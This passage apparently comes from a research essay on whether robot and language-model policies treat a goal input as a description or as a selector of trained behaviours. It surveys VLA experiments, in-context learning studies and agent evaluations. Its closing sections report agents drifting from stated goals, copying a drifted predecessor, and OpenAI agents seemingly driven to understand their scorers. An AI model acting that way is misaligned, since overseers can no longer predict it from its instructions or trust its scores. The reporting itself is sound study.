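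π0 therefore already had most of the movements it needed. When Li used blending, a person chose the two source tasks and the timing of the change, and shortened that timing for one task because the wine bottle stood close to the bowl. The 83% thus measures how well π0's stored routines work when somebody else joins them, much as the house-navigation planner joined the routines of its eight networks. Left to join them from the instruction, π0 managed 9%. Its own ability to combine them wasn't completely absent, though. When Li blended the latents but left the written instruction blank, success was only 25%, so the new instruction did contribute something.

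The other VLAs' trained behaviours may not even have had separable halves. Li tried switching instructions partway through a task on three of them, and they succeeded 0%, 2% and 35% of the time.

### Reaching for a place instead of an object

Some of π0's routines were also tied to places. In one new task, π0 had to put orange juice on the stove. Li put the juice where the wine bottle had stood during training, moved the bottle to where the cream cheese had been, and began the attempt with the internal numbers for moving the wine bottle. The bottle was still within reach, but the arm went to the bottle's old place and took the juice, so π0 seems to have treated "wine bottle" as whatever stood in that spot. Across four tasks of this kind, the method succeeded in 85% of attempts.

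LIBERO-Object shows the same pattern in all four VLAs that Li tested. The target is in the centre of the scene in five of its tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li told the robots to pick up the cream cheese whenever the target was in the centre, and the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner. They still picked up the target in 86% to 99% of attempts, even though the cream cheese and soup were elsewhere in the scene. Choosing between two places takes one bit of information, compared with 3.3 bits for choosing among ten equally likely items. When Li moved the target anywhere else, all four VLAs failed every time. The arm went to the old place, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

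### Which wrong task the robot completes

Success rates like these don't show what π0 did in the 91% of attempts that failed. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, recorded what four published VLAs, already fine-tuned on LIBERO, did when they failed. They wrote five new instructions for the LIBERO-Goal scene, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove", by pairing trained objects with trained targets and reusing the exact phrases from training. The models succeeded in 89% to 97% of attempts on the six trained pick-and-place tasks, but in 2% to 51% on the new pairs.

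For each of the 750 attempts per model, the researchers checked whether the robot completed the instructed task or any of the ten trained ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

| Model | Instructed task | Trained task with the same object | Trained task with the same target | Other trained task | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 38.1 |
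| π0-FAST | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 33.7 |
| π0.5 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 1.9 | 31.3 |

With all four models, the robot completed a trained task instead of the new one in most failures (84% for π0.5). At least 97% of these wrong tasks shared an object or a target with the new instruction, though only two or three of the ten trained tasks do for each instruction.

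π0.5 grasped the wine bottle as instructed, but then put it on the rack, where it had put the bottle in training. π0 usually did the reverse and completed a trained task with the right target but the wrong object. The instruction clearly affected the robot's behaviour, but the robot tended to complete the nearest task it had practised. This resembles the grid agent that trained only on the diagonal and used only one of the two numbers in its goal.

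Some attempts in the last column of the table ended early because the robot failed to grasp anything, so they are weak evidence either way. Success also varied by instruction, which the averages don't show. π0.5 put the cream cheese on the cabinet in 79% of attempts but on the stove in only 22%, and π0-FAST succeeded in 88% of attempts on one of the five new pairs and at most 7% on each of the others. So a goal input can work as a description for some new combinations and as a selector for others.

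### Training on changed instructions

Yang and colleagues blame a "vision shortcut", in which the robot relies on the images instead of the instruction. To test a remedy, they built a simulated task with cubes and plates in four colours. The training recordings showed only the four pairs of matching colours, and the other 12 pairs were kept for testing. A robot trained this way and holding the blue cube can therefore predict from the image alone that the blue plate is the target. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in every attempt at the matching pairs and in 8.4% of attempts at the others.

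The CRAFT method takes an image from a recording and changes only the instruction. For example, the gripper may be holding the blue cube, and the new instruction is to put it on the green plate. No recording shows the right movement for this image and instruction. Other recordings show the robot placing the green cube on the green plate, which requires the same skill, but that movement can't simply be copied because the arm may be starting from a different position.

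Yang and colleagues therefore have the network produce two summaries, which the action expert uses to compute the movement. The skill summary draws on both the image and the instruction, and should capture what the robot has to do now. The state summary draws only on the image. In the example, training combines the skill summary from the changed instruction with the state summary from the green-cube recording, and adjusts the network until they produce the movement in that recording. This can succeed only if the skill summary means "place on the green plate", which the network can get only from the instruction. If the change concerns a later step, such as a different plate while the arm is still reaching for the cube, the correct movement stays the same, so training uses the original movement.

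The table gives success rates, in per cent, on combinations absent from the recordings. In the three-step tasks, the robot also had to press a button of the right colour.

| Model | Two steps, ordinary fine-tuning | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, ordinary fine-tuning | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| π0.5 | 8.4 | 84.2 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

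The method needs both kinds of changed instruction. On the two-step tasks, π0.5 scored 14.7% when all the changes affected the current skill, 0.4% when they affected only later steps, and 84.2% with both kinds. On a real robot arm, CRAFT raised π0.5's success on new pairs from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60. On the trained pairs, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with or without CRAFT.

These gains show that the low scores came largely from the training signal rather than a limit of the networks. They don't show that the instruction now works as a description, because two selectors, one for cubes and one for plates, would also pass this test, as with columns and rows on the grid. Yang and colleagues assume a fixed order of steps and a recording of every skill, so the results don't show how the robot would respond to a purple plate.

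The robot responded to changes of instruction partway through an attempt. When the experimenters named a different cube while the arm was approaching the first one, it turned to the new cube. When they named a different plate after the grasp, it changed course again. The routines therefore aren't fixed sequences that run to the end once started.

### Greek instructions

A robot may also meet a familiar goal in an unfamiliar form. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos, 2026), a September preprint from the Athens company Sophea AI, describes a VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal with instructions in both English and Greek. The VLA was trained on all ten goals. It succeeded in 96.4% of attempts when instructed in English and 48.6% when instructed in Greek.

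The researchers then checked which of the ten goals had been met at the end of each of 100 attempts per language. Of the failures under Greek instructions, 82% ended with the robot having completed a different task, compared with none of the failures under English instructions. The English failures were apparently unsuccessful attempts at the right task. Under Greek instructions, the robot put the bowl on the cabinet in 29 of the 42 attempts where it completed the wrong task, including eight where it had been told to put the wine bottle there. It therefore seems to have defaulted to that task.

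The English figure probably rests on only about four failures, since the policy succeeded in about 96% of attempts. With so few, the true share of English failures that end in a different task could be as high as about half, which is still well below 82%. Kirouane and colleagues also ran a control in which the robot received the Greek instruction for some other task, and 79% of those failures ended with a different task completed. They take the similar figures as a sign that the policy hardly understood the Greek instructions. But a robot that correctly followed the wrong instruction would also count as having completed a different task, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

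The result comes from one policy and one training run, and Kirouane and colleagues warn that the favourite routine may differ in another run. When they repeated the training with only the random starting point changed, success in Greek was 80.2% and 55.2%, and the goals that failed changed too. In one run, the robot put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 94% of attempts, and in the other two it never did. Language models wrote all the Greek, and none of the tasks was new. The study therefore shows how a poorly understood instruction can come to act as a selector, but not how the robot would respond to English instructions for an untrained goal.

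### When the instruction barely matters

The instruction can also have almost no effect on what the robot does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged but named another visible item that the robot could reach. Depending on the model, the robot still went for the original item in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, and for the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the four models had also learned to predict future video, but this ability to foresee some consequences didn't make them follow the instruction. In real scenes, two VLAs still went for the original item in 80.8% and 94.2% of attempts. The instruction did reach the networks, since a simple classifier could identify the newly named item from the internal activity of both VLAs almost perfectly. Instructions had more effect on LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten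 tasks. Replacing the instruction there with a random sentence cut success from about 97% to between 4% and 12%.

### Unseen wording and unseen objects

Some VLAs do much better than this with new instructions, although a selector could explain part of the evidence. When Kirouane and colleagues reworded their English instructions with everyday synonyms, such as "hob" for "stove" and "cupboard" for "cabinet", success fell by only 4.7 points on average, so the policy recognises more than the exact sentences it trained on. But a selector that maps "stove" and "hob" to the same routine would do just as well, because the goal hasn't changed.

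New objects are a better test, and here Xu and colleagues have the most encouraging results. They trace the shortcut to the action expert, which usually starts with random weights and learns from recordings in which images give the task away. Their method, APT, splits the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a),

where v stands for the images and ℓ for the instruction. The first factor measures how plausible a movement is given the images alone, and L measures how well the instruction fits that movement.

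Suppose a red and a blue cube are on the table, the images make reaching for either equally likely, and the instruction fits red nine times better than blue. The robot then reaches for red with probability 0.9. If this scene had always come with the blue task in training, the images alone might give blue a probability of 0.99. The same instruction would then raise red's probability from 0.01 to only 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.08. A robot can register the instruction correctly and still nearly always do what the scene suggests, as Jiang and colleagues observed.

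Xu and colleagues first train the action expert on images and movements without instructions, so that it learns a wide range of plausible movements. They then add the instructions and train the whole policy. In a pick-and-place test with random object positions and camera angles, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts with unseen objects and 92% with unseen containers. The same network trained without the first stage succeeded in 56% and 66%.

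A selector that stores one routine per trained object would have none for a new object, and a robot that goes to remembered places would fail when the positions are random. The object's name must therefore work as a description here, probably because of what the vision-language model already knew. The range is still narrow, since every task is to pick something up and put it down. APT did worse on a harder version of LIBERO in which the instruction names a different object from the same scene. It scored 62% on the Spatial suite but only 17% on Object and 20% on Goal. This improves on earlier VLAs, which scored close to zero, but a user could hardly rely on it.

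Robots can also carry out chains of tasks. Kim and colleagues used a vision-language model to add richer descriptions to existing recordings, such as how the arm moves or where objects are. A second model then wrote such a description for the robot at the start of each task, which raised success on a set of kitchen tasks by 5 points. They report that the system can also handle multi-part tasks, as long as the prompt changes from one subgoal to the next during the run. As when Li switched instructions partway through, whatever supplies the prompts combines the subgoals. A robot with a good planner could therefore pursue many more goals than its VLA could alone.

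### Newer models and the effect of fine-tuning

The newer general-purpose models do not all share this weakness. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded on 50.9% of the new pairs in the LIBERO-Goal scene, compared with 2.9% for the company's earlier π0. According to Xu and colleagues, π0.5's training prevents the action expert's early errors from damaging the language part of the network, which may explain some of the gain. However, GR00T N1.7, another newer model, succeeded on only 2.0%. Physical Intelligence has since presented π0.7, which it describes as "steerable" and as having "emergent capabilities". None of the experiments described here used π0.7, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the best robots of late 2026 perform.

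Defenders of these models can also reply that the experiments create the problem, because a model trained on a huge variety of tasks learns to treat the instruction as a label when it is fine-tuned on only ten tasks, or on four pairs of colours. There is good evidence for part of this. Jiang and colleagues compared π0.5's internal numbers for the same instructions before and after fine-tuning. Before it, the numbers grouped mainly by the object named in the instruction, and afterwards mainly by the scene, though the information about the object was still there. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish what caused the robot's behaviour, and it doesn't show that the robot would have followed instructions before fine-tuning.

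The fine-tuning method also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in π0.5's language part and left the original weights unchanged, success on new colour pairs rose from 8.4% to 46.3%. The same change did not meaningfully help π0 or GR00T N1.7, which stayed below 3%. Protecting what the model already knew can sometimes recover much of the lost ability, but not in every model.

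The choice of tasks may matter even more. In the test by Xu and colleagues that varied positions and camera angles, π0.5 scored 70% with unseen objects. On the LIBERO suites, it scored at most 1% when the instruction named a different object. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough. Kirouane and colleagues found a similar effect on a suite where each scene had only one trained task. Their policy succeeded in 87.8% of attempts with the correct English instruction and in 83.4% with an instruction for a different task. A policy trained this way barely benefits from its instruction, and a test on the same scenes can't detect that.

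The reply is therefore probably right that small, repetitive training sets cause much of the effect, but people who put a VLA on their own robot usually fine-tune it on just such a set. The model may start out able to use an instruction as a description of a goal and end up using it as a label for a trained behaviour, while still scoring above 95% on the trained tasks. Kirouane and colleagues recommend testing in scenes that allow several goals and always including a run with deliberately wrong instructions, which requires one extra evaluation.

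## What language models do with a goal in the prompt

A chatbot also receives its goal as text. It runs on a language model, which learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. That writing includes translations, summaries, quizzes and proofs, so a request to translate a sentence may just select a task the model already knows. It is less clear what the model does when a request describes a task unlike anything in that writing.

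### Locating a task or learning one

In 2021, people usually gave GPT-3 a few solved examples before the real question. The examples improved its answers, and many took this as a sign that it was learning the task from them. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that the examples often only helped the model locate a task it had already learned in pretraining, and that a well-worded instruction could do this without examples. On this view, a prompt selects among the very many behaviours a model learned in training. Later work confirmed that models do locate tasks in this way, but found that they can also do more.

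Jane Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning in 2023. They measured task recognition by giving models examples with randomly shuffled labels. A model can still tell from these that the task is, say, judging film reviews, but it can't learn which reviews are positive. They measured task learning by replacing the labels with meaningless symbols, so the model had to work out from the examples what each symbol stood for. Even small models could recognise tasks. Task learning appeared in larger models and improved with more examples.

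Also in 2023, groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd found that when a language model reads examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", its internal activity contains a list of numbers that encodes the task. They called these lists task vectors and function vectors, respectively. Adding such a vector while the model processes a prompt without examples makes the model produce opposites, much as Li's text latents restored a robot's trained tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong object in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) that researchers mostly found such vectors by trying candidates and keeping the ones that worked, and that different methods sometimes gave contradictory results.

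It is also hard to say which tasks are new to a model, since nobody can list the tasks in its pretraining text. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks they could list.

### A threshold in the number of trained tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the standard experiment of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a simple prediction problem. A task is a list w of eight numbers. Each example pairs a random list x, also of eight numbers, with y = w·x plus noise. The prompt contains up to 16 examples that share the same w, and the network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples. The network never sees w, so the examples are its goal input.

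In training, w came from a fixed set of M tasks. The researchers varied M and tested the networks on new values of w. They compared each network's predictions with those of two estimators that first estimate w from the examples.

The memorising estimator is the best possible one for the trained tasks. It compares the examples with every trained task wᵢ and averages the tasks, giving each a weight proportional to

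exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The other estimator, ridge regression, is the best possible one when w can be any list drawn from a normal distribution. It fits w to the examples directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y collect the examples and I is the identity matrix.

The difference is easy to see with one number instead of eight. Suppose the only trained tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, but the examples come from w = 1.8, so x = 1 gives 1.8 and x = 2 gives 3.6. The squared errors add up to 3.2 for w = 1 and 7.2 for w = 3. This weights w = 1 over w = 3 by a ratio of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, so the memorising estimator gives almost exactly w = 1. Ridge regression gives 9/5.25, or about 1.71. A third example, x = 3 with y = 5.4, brings the ridge estimate to 1.77, while the memorising estimator puts even more weight on w = 1, which is the wrong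 task.

A network that matches the memorising estimator uses its examples to pick among the tasks it was trained on, much as a selector uses its goal input, although it can blend those tasks while the evidence is unclear. A network that matches ridge regression can use its examples to specify any task of this form.

With up to about 64 trained tasks, the transformers matched the memorising estimator, doing as well as possible on the trained tasks and poorly on new ones. With more trained tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression, and with about 33,000 they matched it on new tasks. The memorising estimator still did much worse on new tasks, even with the same 33,000 trained tasks to choose from.

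Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000), because more examples of each trained task pushed the network towards memorising below that range and towards ridge regression above it. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. With 16 and 32 numbers per task, the threshold rose to roughly 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. It only doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of w.

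These networks solved new tasks by doing slightly worse than they could have on the training objective, since the memorising estimator has the lowest possible error on the trained tasks. They also beat a memorising estimator that spread each trained task over a range of nearby values, so they did not simply have a blurred memory of the trained tasks.

### Why the network switches

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memorising solution has to store every trained task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added, while a general solution stays the same size. If training favours simple solutions at first, a network trained on many tasks will find the general one. As training continues, the memorising solution's small advantage in accuracy counts for more, and the network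 may switch to it. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task.

This also explains why a network can lose its ability to solve new tasks. Below the threshold, the networks of Raventós and colleagues first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time before this reversal grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a simplified model of documents and topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the general solution appears first and lasts longer as diversity increases, and then the network specialises in the trained topics.

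*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the prompt. A memorising predictor needs enough evidence to identify its task among those it was trained on, and this gets harder as the number of trained tasks grows. A general predictor only has to estimate a few quantities from the prompt, so its main problem is noise.

In *Task Vector Geometry*, Yan and colleagues found that the amount of data per task matters. If the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks leaves less data for each one. When they kept the data per task constant, their networks kept memorising at every level of diversity they could test. This is somewhat at odds with Raventós and colleagues, who found that, above the threshold, more data per task made networks more general. The training sets differed, and perhaps some of the networks that looked permanently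 general would have started to memorise with much longer training.

A prompt can therefore set an objective at one point in training and select among trained behaviours later, as instructions did for some robots after fine-tuning. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds don't carry over to commercial language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in the models' pretraining text. Their experiment does suggest that more text won't help with new tasks unless the text also becomes more varied.

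### Both uses in one network

Yan and colleagues also showed that one network can use its prompt in both ways. In one of their experiments, each task is a die with its own bias, and the network predicts the next roll from the rolls so far. For example, one trained die might be fair and another might show a six half the time, with the other faces equally likely. After three sixes in a row, the loaded die is 27 times as likely as the fair one. If the rolls come from a new die that shows a six 40% of the time, a network that only retrieves trained dice will settle on the loaded one and predict too many sixes, while a network that counts the rolls will learn the correct rate.

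In the main experiments, three tasks made up 90% of the training data and a varying number of others made up the rest. The researchers defined a task vector as the network's average internal activity on a task after a long prompt, minus its average over all tasks. On the three common tasks, the activity was close to a weighted mixture of their task vectors, and the weights followed the probability that each task was the right one. When the researchers set the weights directly, the predictions shifted towards the matching mixture of tasks.

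For new tasks, however, activity in networks trained on many tasks lay almost entirely outside the directions spanned by the three task vectors. Yan and colleagues then suppressed either the task-vector directions or another set they had identified as important for less familiar tasks. The table gives the percentage of the prompt's benefit that the network lost. Figures above 100 mean that it did worse than it would have without the prompt's help.

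| Kind of task | Task-vector directions suppressed: common tasks | Same: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Same: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 |
| Sequences where each symbol depends on the last | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 |
| Regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 |

Each change damaged one ability and left the other nearly intact, so the network seems to have separate mechanisms for retrieving common tasks and for learning new ones. Finding a task vector in such a network would show which trained task it was retrieving, but would show little about what it was doing with a new one.

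Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The familiar tasks included translating words into French and giving opposites, and the unfamiliar ones applied an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. In 11 of the models, the activity for familiar tasks moved towards the right task vector as the prompt gave more examples, while the activity for unfamiliar tasks stayed mostly outside the directions of the task vectors. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not alter the models' activity to see what would change.

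Task vectors also don't exist for every task. In one experiment, the network had to track nested brackets scattered through a sequence. Its activity depended on the whole history of brackets, so no fixed vector could summarise the task.

### A language model on a grid

Predicting a number or a word doesn't show whether a language model can pursue a goal over many steps, as an agent must. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B received a text map of a grid and had to reach a marked square one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and their walls from none to a full maze.

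The agent chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids but chose the best move only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A routine like the CoinRun agent's "go right" would have failed on the mirrored grids, so the agent was using the position of the marked square.

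The agent also handled subgoals, fetching the key and reaching the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and when two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always override this association. Such a habit counts against the no-rival premise, one of the four needed to infer an agent's aim from its goal input.

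The classifier that reconstructed the grid from the model's internal activity identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually found roughly where the agent and the goal were, but it often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. More than half of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so some mistakes probably came from the model having an inaccurate map of the grid. But there are only four possible moves, so even an inaccurate reconstruction would make some wrong moves look right by chance.

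The researchers could also decode part of the agent's plan. After the model had reasoned about its move in writing, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The researchers could change the agent's behaviour by editing its internal activity only when they edited every layer at once. The map and the plan can therefore be partly decoded, but nobody has shown that the agent uses them in the form the classifiers detect.

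### Using the ability it has

A model can do badly on a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]),

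where R is the score on the task, π is the agent's policy, "random" is an agent that acts at random, and "full" is an agent that makes full use of π's abilities. An agent that uses all of its abilities scores 1 even if those abilities are poor.

In one task, the model can measure some blocks and must build the tallest possible tower out of two of them. Each measurement is typically off by about 10%, so measuring a block several times gives a better estimate of its height. To estimate what the model could do, the researchers asked it separately to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. GD is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

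Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None fully used its abilities on the measuring tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure more than once, then took single measurements. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

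These models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The measure also assumes that a model that does badly on the whole task could work out how to combine the steps. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right idea.

They suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish tasks quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. If so, the models already had an objective to be brief, and someone who read only the instruction to build the tallest tower would have expected more careful work.

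### Problems that nobody had solved

The clearest test of whether a goal can lie outside everything a model has learned is to give the model a problem with no known solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 such problems, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

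GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one statement by finding a counterexample and proved the other, each within about 16 hours. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

A selector couldn't have produced these proofs by replaying a stored answer, since no answer existed. Even if Astra ran a single routine, "prove the statement", the goal's content had to guide the search, because the checker accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement. The two solutions are therefore good evidence that the goal input worked as a specification, at least for some mathematical statements.

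Astra's results don't show that the methods were new. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. So Astra may have passed a very demanding test of combining existing ideas.

The 66 failures are harder to interpret. All of Astra's unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof, as would happen to an agent that was pursuing the goal but lacked the skill or time. Requiring a Lean proof also makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Nobody can calculate δ for these problems, because nobody knows the highest achievable chance of success.

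Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded every time on the two it had solved in the original run, and in a third to a half of attempts on the other three. A single attempt can therefore understate the range of goals an agent can reach.

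By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that companies tend to announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. The fixed-budget run gives a much smaller number, but it is easier to interpret because the budget and the number of problems are known.

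### When the stated goal loses its hold

An agent can start out pursuing the goal in its prompt and later stop. *Technical Report* (2025) calls this goal drift and measures it in agents whose records of instructions and events grew to more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agents faced competing goals in their environment or first had to pursue another goal as a means to the stated one. All of them drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment pushed them towards another goal. This seems to be partly because models become more inclined to continue earlier patterns as the record gets longer.

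Newer agents resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to that goal. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often copied its behaviour and failed to correct course.

This is a problem for the stability premise. The instruction to maximise profits was still in the prompt, but an observer who read it would have made the wrong prediction. The rest of the record works like a second goal input, much as the features of a room may for a household robot. To predict the model's behaviour, an observer would have to read the whole record and know how the model weighs past behaviour against the instruction.

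*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The investigation found that OpenAI's agents, when given a test to complete, seemed mainly driven to understand its scorer. This finding bears most directly on the no-rival premise, since training on scored tasks may have left the agents with a standing objective of scoring well. Alternatively, the agents may have taken completing the test to mean satisfying whatever scored it. In that case they were following the stated goal, but under an interpretation that its readers didn't share.
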